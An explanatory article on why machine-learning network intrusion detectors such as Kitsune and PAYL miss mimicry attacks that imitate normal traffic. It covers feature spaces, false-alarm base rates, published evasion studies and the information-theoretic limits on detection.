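# Why machine-learning intrusion detectors miss attacks that imitate normal network traffic

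## What does an intrusion detector measure, and what is a mimicry attack?

An intrusion detection system, or intrusion detector, is a program or appliance that monitors computers for signs of attack and raises an alarm when it finds them. Network detectors analyse the traffic between machines, while host-based detectors monitor individual devices (Härer and Agostinis, *From Machine Learning to Federated Knowledge Systems*). Many network detectors now use machine learning, which means they learn what to flag from recorded traffic instead of following rules that a person wrote.

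In a mimicry attack, an attacker tries to avoid detection by sending traffic that resembles normal traffic. It only has to resemble normal traffic in the properties that the detector measures. For a network detector, these are often few and simple, such as how fast packets arrive, how large they are, and how regular the gaps between them are.

### From packets to an alarm

Data crosses a network in packets, small blocks that each contain a payload (the content) and headers. The headers carry the sender's and receiver's addresses, port numbers that identify the programs at either end, and control fields. A detector usually groups packets into flows. A flow is the set of packets exchanged between one pair of addresses and ports under one protocol, such as the packets of a single login session.

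For each flow, the detector computes a list of numbers, such as packets per second, average packet size and jitter, which is the variation in the time gaps between successive packets. Some detectors update these numbers with every packet, using running statistics on recent traffic. Suppose a flow has 40 packets in two seconds, with an average size of 600 bytes and gaps that vary by about 8 milliseconds. A detector that uses these three measurements represents the flow only as the point (20, 600, 8). Researchers call the set of measurements the feature space, because each measurement is an axis and each flow is a point.

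The machine-learning model then turns the point into a single score. One common design, the autoencoder, is a neural network that compresses the measurements and then reconstructs them. After training on ordinary traffic, it reconstructs ordinary points well and unusual ones badly, so the size of the error can serve as the score. Another design, the Gaussian mixture model, fits a set of overlapping bell curves to ordinary traffic and computes how densely that traffic lies around a new point, so a low score, rather than a high one, is suspicious.

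Finally, the operator sets the threshold for raising an alarm. They choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, say 0.1%, run the model on normal traffic that it was not trained on, and set the threshold so that at most 0.1% of that traffic crosses it. This step uses no attack traffic. An attack raises an alarm only if the model scores its measurements as more unusual than those of about 99.9% of normal traffic.

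Engineers choose the measurements before any learning starts, and the choice matters more than it would in other uses of machine learning. *KnowML* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a study of how measurements affect detection, contrasts this with image recognition, where the model receives every pixel. Network traffic offers a much larger and more varied set of possible signals, including header fields, timing, the state of each connection, and sequences of events across several protocols. Engineers pick a subset because a network detector has to keep up with live traffic, whereas a program that examines files for malware without that time pressure can use millions of measurements. Encryption narrows the choice further by hiding the payload, which leaves mostly size, timing and headers.

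### Signatures, labels and anomalies

The oldest way to detect an attack is to look for its signature, a pattern known from earlier attacks. Signature matching needs no machine learning and can be precise, but it finds only catalogued patterns, and an attacker can often evade it by changing the attack slightly.

A supervised detector learns from traffic that people have labelled as benign or as an attack. It can learn patterns that nobody wrote down as rules, but it needs diverse, accurately labelled examples, which are scarce in network security.

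An anomaly detector learns from benign traffic alone and flags whatever deviates from it. In principle, it can therefore catch attacks that no one has seen before, which explains much of the research interest in these detectors. The approach assumes that an anomaly is the result of an intrusion. Li and Das (2004) state this assumption in *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors* and call it largely correct but not always true, since some intrusions stay within the bounds of normal behaviour and some harmless activity falls outside them.

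### Why false alarms dominate

A detector's verdict on a piece of traffic can turn out in four ways. It can flag an attack (a true positive, TP) or miss one (a false negative, FN), and it can flag benign traffic (a false positive, FP) or rightly let it pass (a true negative, TN). The usual measures of performance are ratios of these counts:

- True positive rate, also called recall or detection rate: TP / (TP + FN), the share of attack traffic that the detector flags.
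- False positive rate: FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign traffic that it wrongly flags.
- Precision: TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are real.
- F1 score: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two, which is low whenever either of them is low.

A detector with a 1% false positive rate is close to useless on a network, though that rate would be good in many other applications. Guo and colleagues take 10,000 packets a second as a typical load. If the detector judges every packet and nearly all of them are benign, a 1% rate gives 100 false alarms a second. Following earlier work, they treat 0.1% as the practical limit, which still gives 10 a second.

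The rarity of attacks makes the problem worse. If one packet in a thousand belongs to an attack and the detector flags 99% of those, it raises about 10 true alarms a second. The table shows the number of false alarms mixed in with them.

| False positive rate | False alarms per second | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 43 million | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 8.6 million | 9% |
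| 0.1% | 10 | 864,000 | 50% |

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of overlooking this. The detector in the middle row catches 99% of attack packets and wrongly flags only 1% of benign ones, but ten out of eleven of its alarms are false. If attacks are rarer than one packet in a thousand, an even larger share of alarms will be false.

These figures are rough. Software can merge repeated alarms about the same flow, and a detector that judges whole flows makes fewer judgements. But 10,000 packets a second is a modest load. *KNOWML*, another manuscript of the same study, reports hundreds of thousands to millions of packets a second for real networks.

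The F1 score depends on how much of the test data is attack traffic. On a test set that is half attack traffic, the detector in the middle row has a precision of 99% and an F1 score of 99%. With one attack packet in a thousand, its F1 score is about 17%. A detection rate also means little without the corresponding false positive rate. Guo and colleagues point out that researchers accept a false positive rate of 5% in some published evaluations. Lowering that rate requires a more extreme score threshold for raising an alarm, and the first attacks the detector then misses are those closest to normal traffic.

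### The origin of the idea

The theory of mimicry began with host-based detectors. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) developed an idea that Wagner and Dean had sketched the year before. Its main example was a detector called pH, which monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as a request to open a file. During training, pH stores the sequences of six consecutive calls that a program makes in normal use. Later, it counts the sequences it has not stored, on the assumption that a hijacked program will behave in unfamiliar ways.

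Wagner and Soto described the problem using two sets. A is the set of all call sequences that the detector accepts without an alarm, and M is the set of all sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack is possible if and only if A and M overlap.

Researchers commonly tested detectors on a collection of known attacks. Such a test shows only that a few members of M are outside A. It gives no assurance about the rest of M, where an attacker who knows the detector will look. For detectors like pH, the two sets are also simple enough in structure that a computer can search their overlap directly, which took less than a second in the experiments.

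The test case was a published attack on a file-transfer server, and pH detected the original version. The first search found no overlap, because every version of the attack that counted as equivalent would have produced unfamiliar runs. Wagner and Soto then widened M to include a different sequence of actions with similarly harmful results. After a few hours, they had a sequence with no unfamiliar runs. Because it scored zero, pH would have missed it at any alarm threshold.

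They checked the sequence against the stored database but never ran it as a live attack, and they examined only one attack on one application, under one operating system, with one detector. They acknowledged that this shows the risk exists but gives little indication of its size.

Wagner and Soto's advice to designers also applies directly to network detectors. The systems they reviewed recorded which calls a program made, but almost all ignored the arguments, so they treated opening a harmless file and opening the password file as the same event. Wagner and Soto recommended recording the arguments and whether each call succeeded, and keeping the database of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible. Both changes shrink A, but removing sequences from the database can cause false alarms when legitimate programs produce them. An added measurement can instead let the detector distinguish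 two events that it previously treated as the same.

### An early reply

Li and Das thought the danger smaller than this suggests. They analysed stide, a close relative of pH, and called a sequence of events "foreign" if it never occurs in the training data. A minimum foreign sequence is a foreign sequence that contains no shorter one. Take a training record that consists of the events a, b, a, and an attack that produces a, b, a, b, a. A detector that examines events two at a time finds only ab and ba, both familiar. One that examines three at a time finds bab, which is foreign, and raises an alarm. In general stide can detect an attack exactly when its window is at least as long as the attack's shortest minimum foreign sequence. Mimicry, in these terms, means removing the short foreign sequences until only ones too long for the window are left. (A very long window is no remedy, because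 then normal behaviour starts to produce foreign sequences too.)

Li and Das then counted minimum foreign sequences in recorded intrusions. A few intrusions had only a handful, but many had dozens. Both runs of one attack had 68, and a run of another had 78. An attacker would have to eliminate all of them to go undetected, which Li and Das argued would greatly discourage mimicry.

The counts do show that ordinary attacks, which make no effort to hide, tend to produce many foreign sequences at once. They are weaker evidence about attackers who try to hide, because the original attack's count does not show how many foreign sequences would remain in the best variant an attacker could find. Wagner and Soto started with an attack that pH caught, and their search found a substitute with no foreign sequences. Li and Das also judged stide unsuitable for detecting intrusions on the Internet, where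 behaviour is too dynamic and changes over time.

### From hosts to networks

Network detectors generally use coarser descriptions than a sequence of system calls. *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, USENIX Security Symposium, 2006) applied mimicry to a network detector called PAYL. PAYL records how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in the payloads of normal packets, with separate profiles for different packet lengths. It flags packets whose byte frequencies are far from the matching profile.

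Attackers already had tools that made each copy of an attack look different. The copies evaded signature matching, but they did not look like normal traffic, so PAYL detected them. Fogla and colleagues showed that an attack could also match PAYL's profile of normal traffic. At every packet length they tried, this blended attack scored well below the threshold that was strict enough to detect the older attacks. An attacker could learn a usable approximation of the profile from between 8 and 40 normal packets. Even when PAYL was allowed to flag one normal packet in ten, a rate too high for practical use, an attack of five packets could evade detection.

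The experiment gave the attacker considerable advantages by assuming that they know which detector is in use and already control a machine that exchanges normal traffic with the target. Fogla and colleagues justified the first assumption by arguing that keeping the detector secret is a weak defence, as Wagner and Soto had argued before them.

A richer version of PAYL profiles pairs of adjacent bytes instead of single bytes, so it captures some information about their order. It consistently gave the blended attacks higher anomaly scores, but it gave normal packets higher scores too. The threshold therefore had to rise to keep false alarms down, which removed most of the advantage. Fogla and colleagues judged this version only marginally more effective, and it needed far more memory. A new measurement helps only if it separates attacks from normal traffic by more than normal traffic already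 varies.

They traced the weakness to the kind of information detectors use. A fast network detector can compute only simple statistics, which do not fully represent normal traffic. They suggested several remedies, including combining models built on independent measurements and choosing some measurements at random so that an attacker could not know what to match. They had only preliminary results for the random choice, and they warned that too many measurements could raise the error rate.

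### An anomaly is not an attack

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made a broader criticism in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), arguing that machine learning is good at finding things that resemble what it has seen before. A spam filter works because it has seen plenty of spam and plenty of ordinary mail, and only has to decide which of the two a new message resembles more. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic and must recognise whatever does not belong, which is a harder problem and one that suits these methods less well.

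They also objected to treating an anomaly as though it were an attack. A model can detect that traffic is rare, but whether it is malicious depends on its purpose and effect. A harmless large file transfer or video stream can push packet and byte rates as high as some floods do. A detector that treats anomalies as attacks therefore raises false alarms on harmless traffic that looks unusual and misses attacks that look normal, including mimicry attacks.

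### Three ways to look normal

An attack on a network can look normal for different reasons, and the reason determines what a defender could do about it.

A mimicry attack may keep the measured quantities within their normal range. Many detectors rely on throughput, the volume of traffic over time, because floods of packets raise it noticeably. *KNOWML* lists attacks that do harm without noticeably raising throughput, which are called non-throughput attacks. Some low-rate attacks on TCP, the protocol that delivers data reliably and in order, use short bursts that don't stand out in the average volume. Password-guessing attacks can run inside a single lasting connection, so a detector that counts connections counts only one.

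What gives an attack away may also be a property that the detector does not measure, which makes it an out-of-dimension attack. For example, Nkiller2 is a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unavailable to its users. It manipulates the TCP window, a header field that tells the sender how much data the receiver can accept, without changing packet sizes or the gaps between packets. A detector such as Kitsune, which measures sizes and jitter but not the window, therefore gets measurements similar to those of a benign flow. Wagner and Soto, like Fogla and colleagues, considered attackers who study the detector and shape their attacks to look normal to it, but someone using Nkiller2 could evade detection without deliberately imitating normal traffic or even knowing that a detector exists.

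Finally, an attacker may spread the attack over many sources. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many machines send traffic to one victim, and each may send no more than a legitimate visitor would. When that happens, a detector that judges each flow separately misses the attack, because no single flow is abnormal. The total traffic arriving at the victim is abnormal, but a detector can detect this only if it is built to add up traffic by destination.

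## How do assumptions about rate and jitter get built into a detector?

Engineers include a measurement as a feature because they expect attacks to change it or because it is easy to collect. Both reasons favour packet rate, packet size and timing. Kitsune, an anomaly detector that researchers widely use as a baseline, is a good example because its paper, *Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman et al., 2018), gives both the formulas and the reasoning behind them.

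Kitsune was designed to run on a simple router with little memory, so it handles each packet once, updates a set of running totals and discards the packet. The totals depend only on when each packet arrived, how large it was, and which addresses and ports it travelled between.

### Running totals that fade

Kitsune sorts packets into streams, such as all the packets from one source address. For each stream it keeps a count N, a sum LS and a sum of squares SS. When a new value x arrives (a packet size, for example), it adds 1 to N, x to LS and x² to SS. These totals are enough to compute the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from the mean:

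- Mean: μ = LS / N
- Standard deviation: σ = √(SS / N − (LS / N)²)

Suppose the gaps between five packets are 70, 130, 70 and 130 milliseconds. The number of gaps is N = 4, their sum is LS = 400, and the sum of their squares is SS = 43,600. The mean gap is 100 ms, and the jitter, measured as the standard deviation, is √(10,900 − 10,000) = 30 ms. Kitsune can compute both from N, LS and SS without storing the individual gaps.

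Kitsune makes old values fade so that its totals reflect current traffic. Before each update, it multiplies all the stream's totals by 2^(−λt), where t is the number of seconds since the last update and λ sets the speed of the decay. The count N then becomes a weight, w, which is usually not a whole number. A packet adds 1 to the weight when it arrives, and that contribution halves every 1/λ seconds.

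Kitsune runs five copies of the totals, with λ set to 5, 3, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, which gives half-lives of 0.2, 0.33, 1, 10 and 100 seconds. Old packets fade gradually and never drop out at a fixed age, so Mirsky and colleagues are speaking loosely when they describe windows reaching from 100 milliseconds to one minute into the past. For a steady stream of r packets a second, the weight settles near 1.44 × r / λ, so it measures packet rate.

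### From totals to 115 measurements

Whenever a packet arrives, Kitsune looks up the streams it belongs to. It groups traffic in four ways: by the sender's hardware and IP addresses together, by the sender's IP address alone, by the pair of IP addresses, and by the pair of addresses and ports. For each of the five decay speeds it computes 23 measurements:

- the weight w for each of the four groupings (4 measurements of packet rate);
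- the mean and standard deviation of packet size for each grouping (8);
- the weight, mean and standard deviation of the gaps between packets, for the pair of IP addresses (3);
- four statistics that combine the packet sizes in the two directions of a conversation, for the pair of addresses and for the pair of addresses and ports (8).

If i and j are the two directions, the combined statistics are:

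- Magnitude: √(μᵢ² + μⱼ²)
- Radius: √((σᵢ²)² + (σⱼ²)²)
- Approximate covariance: SRᵢⱼ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)
- Correlation: covariance / (σᵢ σⱼ)

SRᵢⱼ is another fading total of products of residuals, which are the amounts by which packet sizes in each direction differ from their means. Magnitude is high when packets are large in either direction, and radius is high when their sizes vary a lot. Covariance and correlation are high when large packets in one direction tend to accompany large packets in the other, as they might in a regular exchange of requests and replies.

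Five sets of 23 make 115 measurements, although Guo and colleagues note that the released code computes only 100. Every measurement is a statistic of packet rate, size or timing. None uses the TCP window, the TCP flags (which mark a packet as opening or closing a connection, for example) or anything in the payload.

### The attacks the designers had in mind

Mirsky and colleagues explain their choice with two examples. A single packet sent to open a connection may be harmless, or it may be one of millions sent to overwhelm a server. The packet looks the same in both cases, so a detector has to measure how many similar packets arrive with it. The other example is a surveillance camera whose video stream suddenly shows more jitter. The contents may be legitimate, but the change in timing can mean that someone is intercepting the stream.

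Interception raises jitter only if it delays some packets more than others. A constant delay shifts every arrival time equally, so the gaps between packets stay the same. If the delays vary independently from packet to packet with a standard deviation of s, the variance of the gaps rises by 2s². A stream with 1 ms of jitter would have √(1 + 2 × 2²) = 3 ms after passing through a device whose delays vary by 2 ms. That change would be conspicuous for a camera that sends video at a steady pace. On a connection that already has 30 ms of jitter, the same device would raise it to only about 30.1 ms, which would be much harder to notice.

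The test network suited these ideas. Its eight cameras were models that sent between 195 and 350 packets a second on average. The attacks on it included three kinds of denial of service, three kinds of interception or video injection, and two kinds of probing for weaknesses. A ninth attack, on a separate network of household devices, infected a camera with Mirai, malware that scans for further victims. In some of the interception attacks, the malicious packets never passed the router that Kitsune was monitoring, so Kitsune could detect those attacks only through their effect on the timing of other packets.

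Packet rate alone was enough to detect Mirai. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) compared Kitsune with a simple rule that counts packets in a sliding ten-second window and raises an alarm if the count is unusually high or low. The rule outperformed Kitsune at low false positive rates. Testing on an attack this obvious from packet rate cannot show whether Kitsune's other measurements are useful.

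### Grouping, reconstruction and the threshold

Before Kitsune can score anything, it must group the measurements it will process together. During training it tracks how strongly each pair of measurements correlates and defines their distance as 1 minus the correlation, so two that rise and fall together are close. It then joins the closest measurements into groups, and those into larger groups, until they form a tree. Finally it splits the tree from the top down until no group has more than m measurements. Mirsky and colleagues tested m = 1 and m = 10.

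Each group gets its own small autoencoder, whose middle layer has about three-quarters as many neurons as inputs. The autoencoder therefore cannot copy its inputs and has to learn how they vary together. Small networks are also faster. In a speed test with 198 measurements, a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, processed about 1,000 packets a second with one large autoencoder and about 5,400 with 35 small ones.

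The error of an autoencoder with n inputs x and reconstructions y is the root mean squared error:

- RMSE = √(((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²) / n)

A final autoencoder takes the errors from all the groups as input and reconstructs them, and its own reconstruction error is the anomaly score. Kitsune can therefore detect some attacks that separate limits on each feature would miss. If large packets always came at low packet rates in training, then large packets at a high rate can get a high anomaly score even though each value is normal on its own.

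Kitsune's simplest threshold is the largest score in training, multiplied by a sensitivity factor of at least 1. Mirsky and colleagues also suggest fitting a probability distribution to the training scores and flagging only scores that would be very rare under it. Either way, Kitsune computes the score from rates, sizes and gaps.

### One benign client and two attacks

Suppose a benign client sends 10 packets a second, with gaps that alternate between 70 and 130 ms, as in the earlier example, and sizes that alternate between 500 and 700 bytes. An attacker floods the same server with 1,000 packets a second, all of 60 bytes and exactly 1 ms apart. A second attacker matches the benign client's packet sizes and intervals, but does harm through the value of a header field that Kitsune does not measure.

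The table gives five of the measurements for λ = 1, after each client has been sending for a while. With regular gaps of g seconds, the weight is 1 / (1 − 2^(−g)), or about 15 for gaps of 0.1 seconds and 1,443 for gaps of 0.001 seconds. All values are rounded.

| Measurement | Benign client | Flood | Unmeasured header field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet weight w | 15 | 1,443 | 15 |
| Mean packet size (bytes) | 600 | 60 | 600 |
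| Standard deviation of size (bytes) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Mean gap (ms) | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Jitter (ms) | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The last column equals the first exactly, and would for all five values of λ. Each update uses only the time since the last packet and the new size or gap, not the header field. Two clients that start with the same totals and send packets of the same sizes at the same intervals will therefore have the same totals after every packet.

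This assumes that the server's replies also stay the same. If the attack slows the server down or changes its replies, the difference can show in the statistics that combine both directions, or in the traffic of other clients. A real attack may therefore affect Kitsune's measurements, but only through the damage it does, and perhaps only after that damage has begun.

Kitsune's rescaling makes the flood easy to detect, almost regardless of what the autoencoders learn. Kitsune rescales each measurement using its smallest and largest values in training, so that the training data lie between 0 and 1. Suppose w ranged from 5 to 25 in training. The benign client's 15 becomes (15 − 5) / (25 − 5) = 0.5, while the flood's 1,443 becomes 71.9. The autoencoder's outputs always lie between 0 and 1, so its reconstruction of that value is wrong by at least 70.9. In a group of ten measurements, this alone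 makes the error at least 22, whereas no error in training can exceed 1. The last autoencoder rescales the errors in the same way and cannot reconstruct such a large one either.

A very slow client cannot move this measurement nearly as far. Each arriving packet adds 1 to the weight, so w is at least 1 at every update, and a value of 1 rescales to only −0.2. The client's mean gap between packets can grow without limit, but it will look unusual only if no benign connection was idle for as long during training. The measurements Kitsune uses and the way it rescales them make it more sensitive to a rise in packet rate than to a fall, even though it has no rule that attacks are fast.

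### Two feature spaces built on flows

Kitsune evaluates each packet against recent traffic, but many other detectors wait for a flow to end and then summarise it. A common format for these summaries is NetFlow, which Cisco developed in the 1990s and most routers and switches can now produce. Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann (2021), in *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets*, proposed 43 NetFlow measurements as a standard so that researchers could compare detectors across datasets. Much of their argument was practical, since networks already collect this information and can do so without reading payloads.

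The 43 measurements do not include the gaps between packets. Twenty are counts of packets or bytes, packet sizes, durations or transfer rates. The rest include addresses, TCP flags, retransmissions, the largest TCP window in each direction, and time to live (TTL), a counter that each router on the path reduces by one. Packet count and duration give the benign client's average rate but not its 30 ms of jitter. *Temporal Analysis of NetFlow Datasets for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) describes a version of the set from the same year that adds the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of the gaps.

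CICFlowMeter, a program by the makers of several widely used datasets, gives much more weight to timing. The feature list on the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* page has 75 entries. Of these, 61 are counts, sizes, rates or durations, including 14 that describe gaps between packets. Another 12 count TCP flags, and the last two record the initial TCP window in each direction. These TCP features let detectors using CICFlowMeter catch most Nkiller2 traffic in Guo and colleagues' tests, while detectors using Kitsune's measurements caught none.

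Researchers who use the program sometimes state the assumption. *AntibotV* (2024), a study of botnet detection in vehicle networks, recommends the timing measurements for detecting denial of service because "the time interval between successive packets is too short". It also describes large increases in traffic as symptoms of such attacks. Both statements are true of floods, but not of attacks that exhaust a server while sending very little traffic.

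| | Kitsune | NetFlow-based set (2021) | CICFlowMeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 115 | 43 | about 80 |
| What it describes | recent traffic, at each packet | one flow | one flow |
| How it groups traffic | by source, address pair and connection | by flow | by flow |
| Gaps between packets | yes | no | yes |
| TCP flags | no | yes | yes |
| TCP window | no | largest value | initial value |
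| Totals by destination | no | no | no |

How a feature space records a field matters as well as whether it does. The largest TCP window in a flow stays the same if the window shrinks later, and so does the initial one. (Guo and colleagues extracted their NetFlow measurements with a different program from the one Sarhan and colleagues used, so their version may not match this list exactly.)

Averaging over a whole flow can also hide a change that would show up in Kitsune's short windows. CICFlowMeter ends a flow when the connection closes or a time limit runs out, and *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen) reports a limit of 120 seconds for one of the institute's datasets. If a flow carries 10 packets a second for 119 seconds and 1,000 packets in the remaining second, its average is only about 18 packets a second. CICFlowMeter would still record some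 very short gaps between packets, but the NetFlow-based set of 2021 has no gap measurements.

None of the three feature spaces adds up all the traffic going to one destination. If 100 machines each send to a server exactly as the benign client does, the server receives 1,000 packets a second, as many as in the flood. In both flow-based sets, this appears as 100 flows, each with the same values as the benign client's. Kitsune does total everything that each source sends, and the server is also a source. If the server answers every packet, the weight of its outgoing traffic will rise to about 1,443. Guo and colleagues credit Kitsune's grouping by source for its better results on distributed floods.

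### How labelled attacks teach the same assumption

Whether a supervised detector learns to ignore rate and timing depends on which attacks are in its training examples. Sarhan and colleagues converted four public datasets to NetFlow format and counted the flows of each type. Denial-of-service attacks, including distributed ones, make up 93% of the attack flows in BoT-IoT, 83% in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 25% in ToN-IoT, where scanning is the largest category, and 6% in UNSW-NB15. They make up 78% of the attack flows in the four datasets combined.

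Not all of these are floods. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 includes Slowloris, for example, which occupies a web server's connections with incomplete requests and needs very little bandwidth. But floods produce huge numbers of packets, and often of flows, so they easily outnumber other attacks in a dataset. The largest class in CICIoT2023, a newer dataset with 33 attack types, is also a flood, according to *Intrusion Detection Framework for Internet of Things with Rule Induction*.

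Suppose a training set has 1,000 benign flows, all below 100 packets a second, and 1,000 attack flows, of which 930 are floods above that rate and 70 are slower attacks. The rule "flag anything above 100 packets a second" classifies 1,930 flows correctly, or 96.5%. Training favours learning this rule early, and all other patterns together can then add at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. A supervised detector trained on these flows would also tend to treat a low rate as evidence of benign traffic, whereas an anomaly detector may flag a client for being unusually slow.

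Some trained models depend heavily on rate and timing. *Evaluating Standard Feature Sets Towards Increased Generalisability and Explainability* (Sarhan, Layeghy and Portmann, 2021) measured this in a neural network and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It used Shapley values, which estimate how much each measurement contributes to a model's predictions by averaging its effect over different combinations of the others. On the CICFlowMeter version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the two most influential measurements for the neural network were packets per second in each direction. On BoT-IoT, the random forest relied most on the minimum and mean gaps between the sender's packets, and nine of its top 20 measurements were gap measurements.

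The most influential features were different on the NetFlow-based version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They included TCP and TTL measurements, and the largest TCP window sent by the server ranked first for the neural network and second for the random forest. So supervised models do not always rely on rate and timing, and can use header fields when the feature set includes them and they help to separate the training examples. Using these fields does not require a model to recognise how an attack works. Sarhan and colleagues had to remove the TTL measurements from their UNSW-NB15 experiments because TTL correlated so strongly with the labels that a model could have relied on it alone.

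## Why can no model find an attack that the measurements do not show?

In the worked example of Kitsune, the second attacker's measurements are identical to the benign client's. Replacing the autoencoders with a better model would not help, because any model computes its score from the measurements alone and so gives identical measurements the same score. Most attacks resemble benign traffic less closely, but probability theory limits how well any model can detect an attack at a given degree of resemblance.

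### The limit and its proof

Let P be the probability distribution of attack traffic and Q that of benign traffic. The feature map f is the procedure that turns a piece of traffic x, such as a flow, into its measurements f(x). Write f(P) and f(Q) for the resulting distributions of measurements. Then, for any detector that works from f(x):

- true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(f(P), f(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q)

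TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

To prove the first inequality, suppose f(x) can take a finite number of values z. (For continuous measurements, integrals replace the sums.) Let p(z) and q(z) be the probabilities of z for attack and benign traffic, and let g(z) be the probability that the detector flags z, which is 0 or 1 unless the detector makes random choices. Then:

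- true positive rate − false positive rate = Σ g(z) × (p(z) − q(z))

This sum is largest if the detector flags every z for which p(z) is greater than q(z) and nothing else. It then equals the sum of the positive differences, which is the total variation distance. Take a detector whose only measurement is whether the packet rate is low, medium or high:

| Packet rate | Attack traffic | Benign traffic | Difference |
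|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 70% | −20 |
| Medium | 30% | 25% | +5 |
| High | 20% | 5% | +15 |

The positive differences add up to 20 percentage points. No rule based on these rates, however complex, can achieve a larger gap between the share of attacks it catches and the share of benign traffic it wrongly flags. A detector reaches this limit by flagging medium and high rates, which catches 50% of attacks and wrongly flags 30% of benign traffic. Flagging only high rates catches 20% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of benign traffic, a gap of 15 points.

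The second inequality is a case of the data processing inequality, which holds that processing data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. For any set A of measurements, the set of all traffic whose measurements fall in A has the same probability as A under each distribution. A detector with the full traffic can therefore achieve any gap that a detector with only the measurements can. The reverse is false, because no rule on the measurements can separate two flows whose measurements are equal. The same argument applies to each later step, so rescaling the measurements or passing them through the layers of a neural network cannot restore the information that f removed.

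In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, a study of hidden radio signals, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) use the same limit in the form of a sum: for the best test, the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to 1 − TV. Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya (2026) express it as an accuracy in *SwarmReconGuard*. If attacks and benign traffic are equally common, the best possible accuracy is ½(1 + TV), or 60% in the example above.

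### When the measurements match exactly

If f(P) and f(Q) are the same, the total variation distance between them is 0 and the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. A detector set to 0.1% false alarms then catches 0.1% of attacks, no better than flagging packets at random, whatever its architecture, size or training data. If a network carries 10,000 packets a second and one in a thousand belongs to such an attack, the detector flags one attack packet every 100 seconds, along with about 1,000 benign ones.

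The full traffic may still contain conclusive evidence. If the attack depends on a header value that never occurs in benign traffic, TV(P, Q) is 1, and a rule that checks for that value catches every attack without a false alarm. But if a detector does not record the header, and its measurements of the attack match those of benign traffic, the distance between the two sets of measurements is 0. Nkiller2 comes close to this case for detectors that use Kitsune's measurements.

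A high average score can hide such a failure. Suppose 93% of the attack flows in a test set are obvious floods and the other 7% match benign traffic exactly. A detector can score 93% overall and still do no better than chance on the 7%, so the limit is most informative when researchers calculate it separately for each attack variant.

### Shared measurements in a real dataset

In *Towards an Information-Theoretic Framework for Analyzing Intrusion Detection Systems*, Gu, Fogla and colleagues derived a similar limit using mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They proved that, however good the classifier is, knowing the detector's verdict cannot remove a larger share of the uncertainty about whether a record is an attack than knowing the measurements does.

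Gu and colleagues then examined the KDD Cup 1999 dataset, which describes each connection by 41 measurements. Of 7,741 records of an attack called snmpgetattack, 7,593 had exactly the same measurements as some normal connections. About 12% of normal connections shared measurements with these attack records, so a detector that flagged every connection with those measurements would have a false positive rate at least that high. They suggested adding a measurement that could separate the attack from normal connections, such as whether the connection uses SNMP, a protocol for managing network devices.

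Across all the attacks in the dataset, however, most of the loss came from the classifiers rather than the measurements. The measurements removed 96% of the uncertainty, while the verdicts of three standard classifiers removed only 38%, 43% and 56%, so a better classifier could have helped. The 96% is a rough estimate. Ignoring near matches raises it, and treating measurements that nearly always come from attacks as if they were evenly split between attacks and normal traffic lowers it. Still, it shows that a detector's failure does not prove the evidence was missing.

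A higher limit does not guarantee a better detector. When Gu and colleagues added 19 traffic measurements to a set of 22, the limit rose from 81% to 96%, but the decision tree they tested improved only from 40% to 43%.

### When the measurements partly overlap

Suppose the jitter of benign clients follows a bell curve with a mean of 30 ms and a standard deviation of 5 ms. An attack produces the same curve shifted to a mean of 45 ms. If we measure jitter from the benign mean, in units of the benign standard deviation, benign traffic is N(0,1) and the attack is N(3,1), where the first number is the mean and the second the variance. A closer imitation, with a mean of 35 ms, is N(1,1).

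The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best rule for any chosen false positive rate: flag the values for which the ratio p/q is highest. Here the ratio rises steadily with jitter, so the best rule is to flag everything above a threshold. For a false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold has to be 3.09 standard deviations above the benign mean, or about 45.5 ms. That is just above the mean of the first attack, so more than half of its traffic passes.

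| | Attack at N(3,1) | Attack at N(1,1) | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught at 10% false positives | 95.7% | 38.9% | 10% |
| Caught at 1% false positives | 75.0% | 9.2% | 1% |
| Caught at 0.1% false positives | 46.4% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Total variation distance | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0 |

These are the best results any model can achieve from this one measurement. The total variation distance gives only a loose upper limit on detection at low false alarm rates. For N(3,1), that limit is about 87% of attacks at a 0.1% false alarm rate, but the best rule catches 46.4%. The distance equals the largest gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate at any threshold. Here that gap occurs at 37.5 ms, where a detector catches 93.3% of attacks and wrongly flags 6.7% of benign traffic.

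### A normal value is not a normal distribution

An attacker can keep every measurement within its normal range and still not match the benign distribution. Suppose an attack tool holds its jitter around 30 ms, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 ms. In the same units as before, its distribution is N(0, 0.01). Each value is typical of benign traffic, but the total variation distance from benign traffic is 0.80 because the tool's jitter varies much less than that of benign clients.

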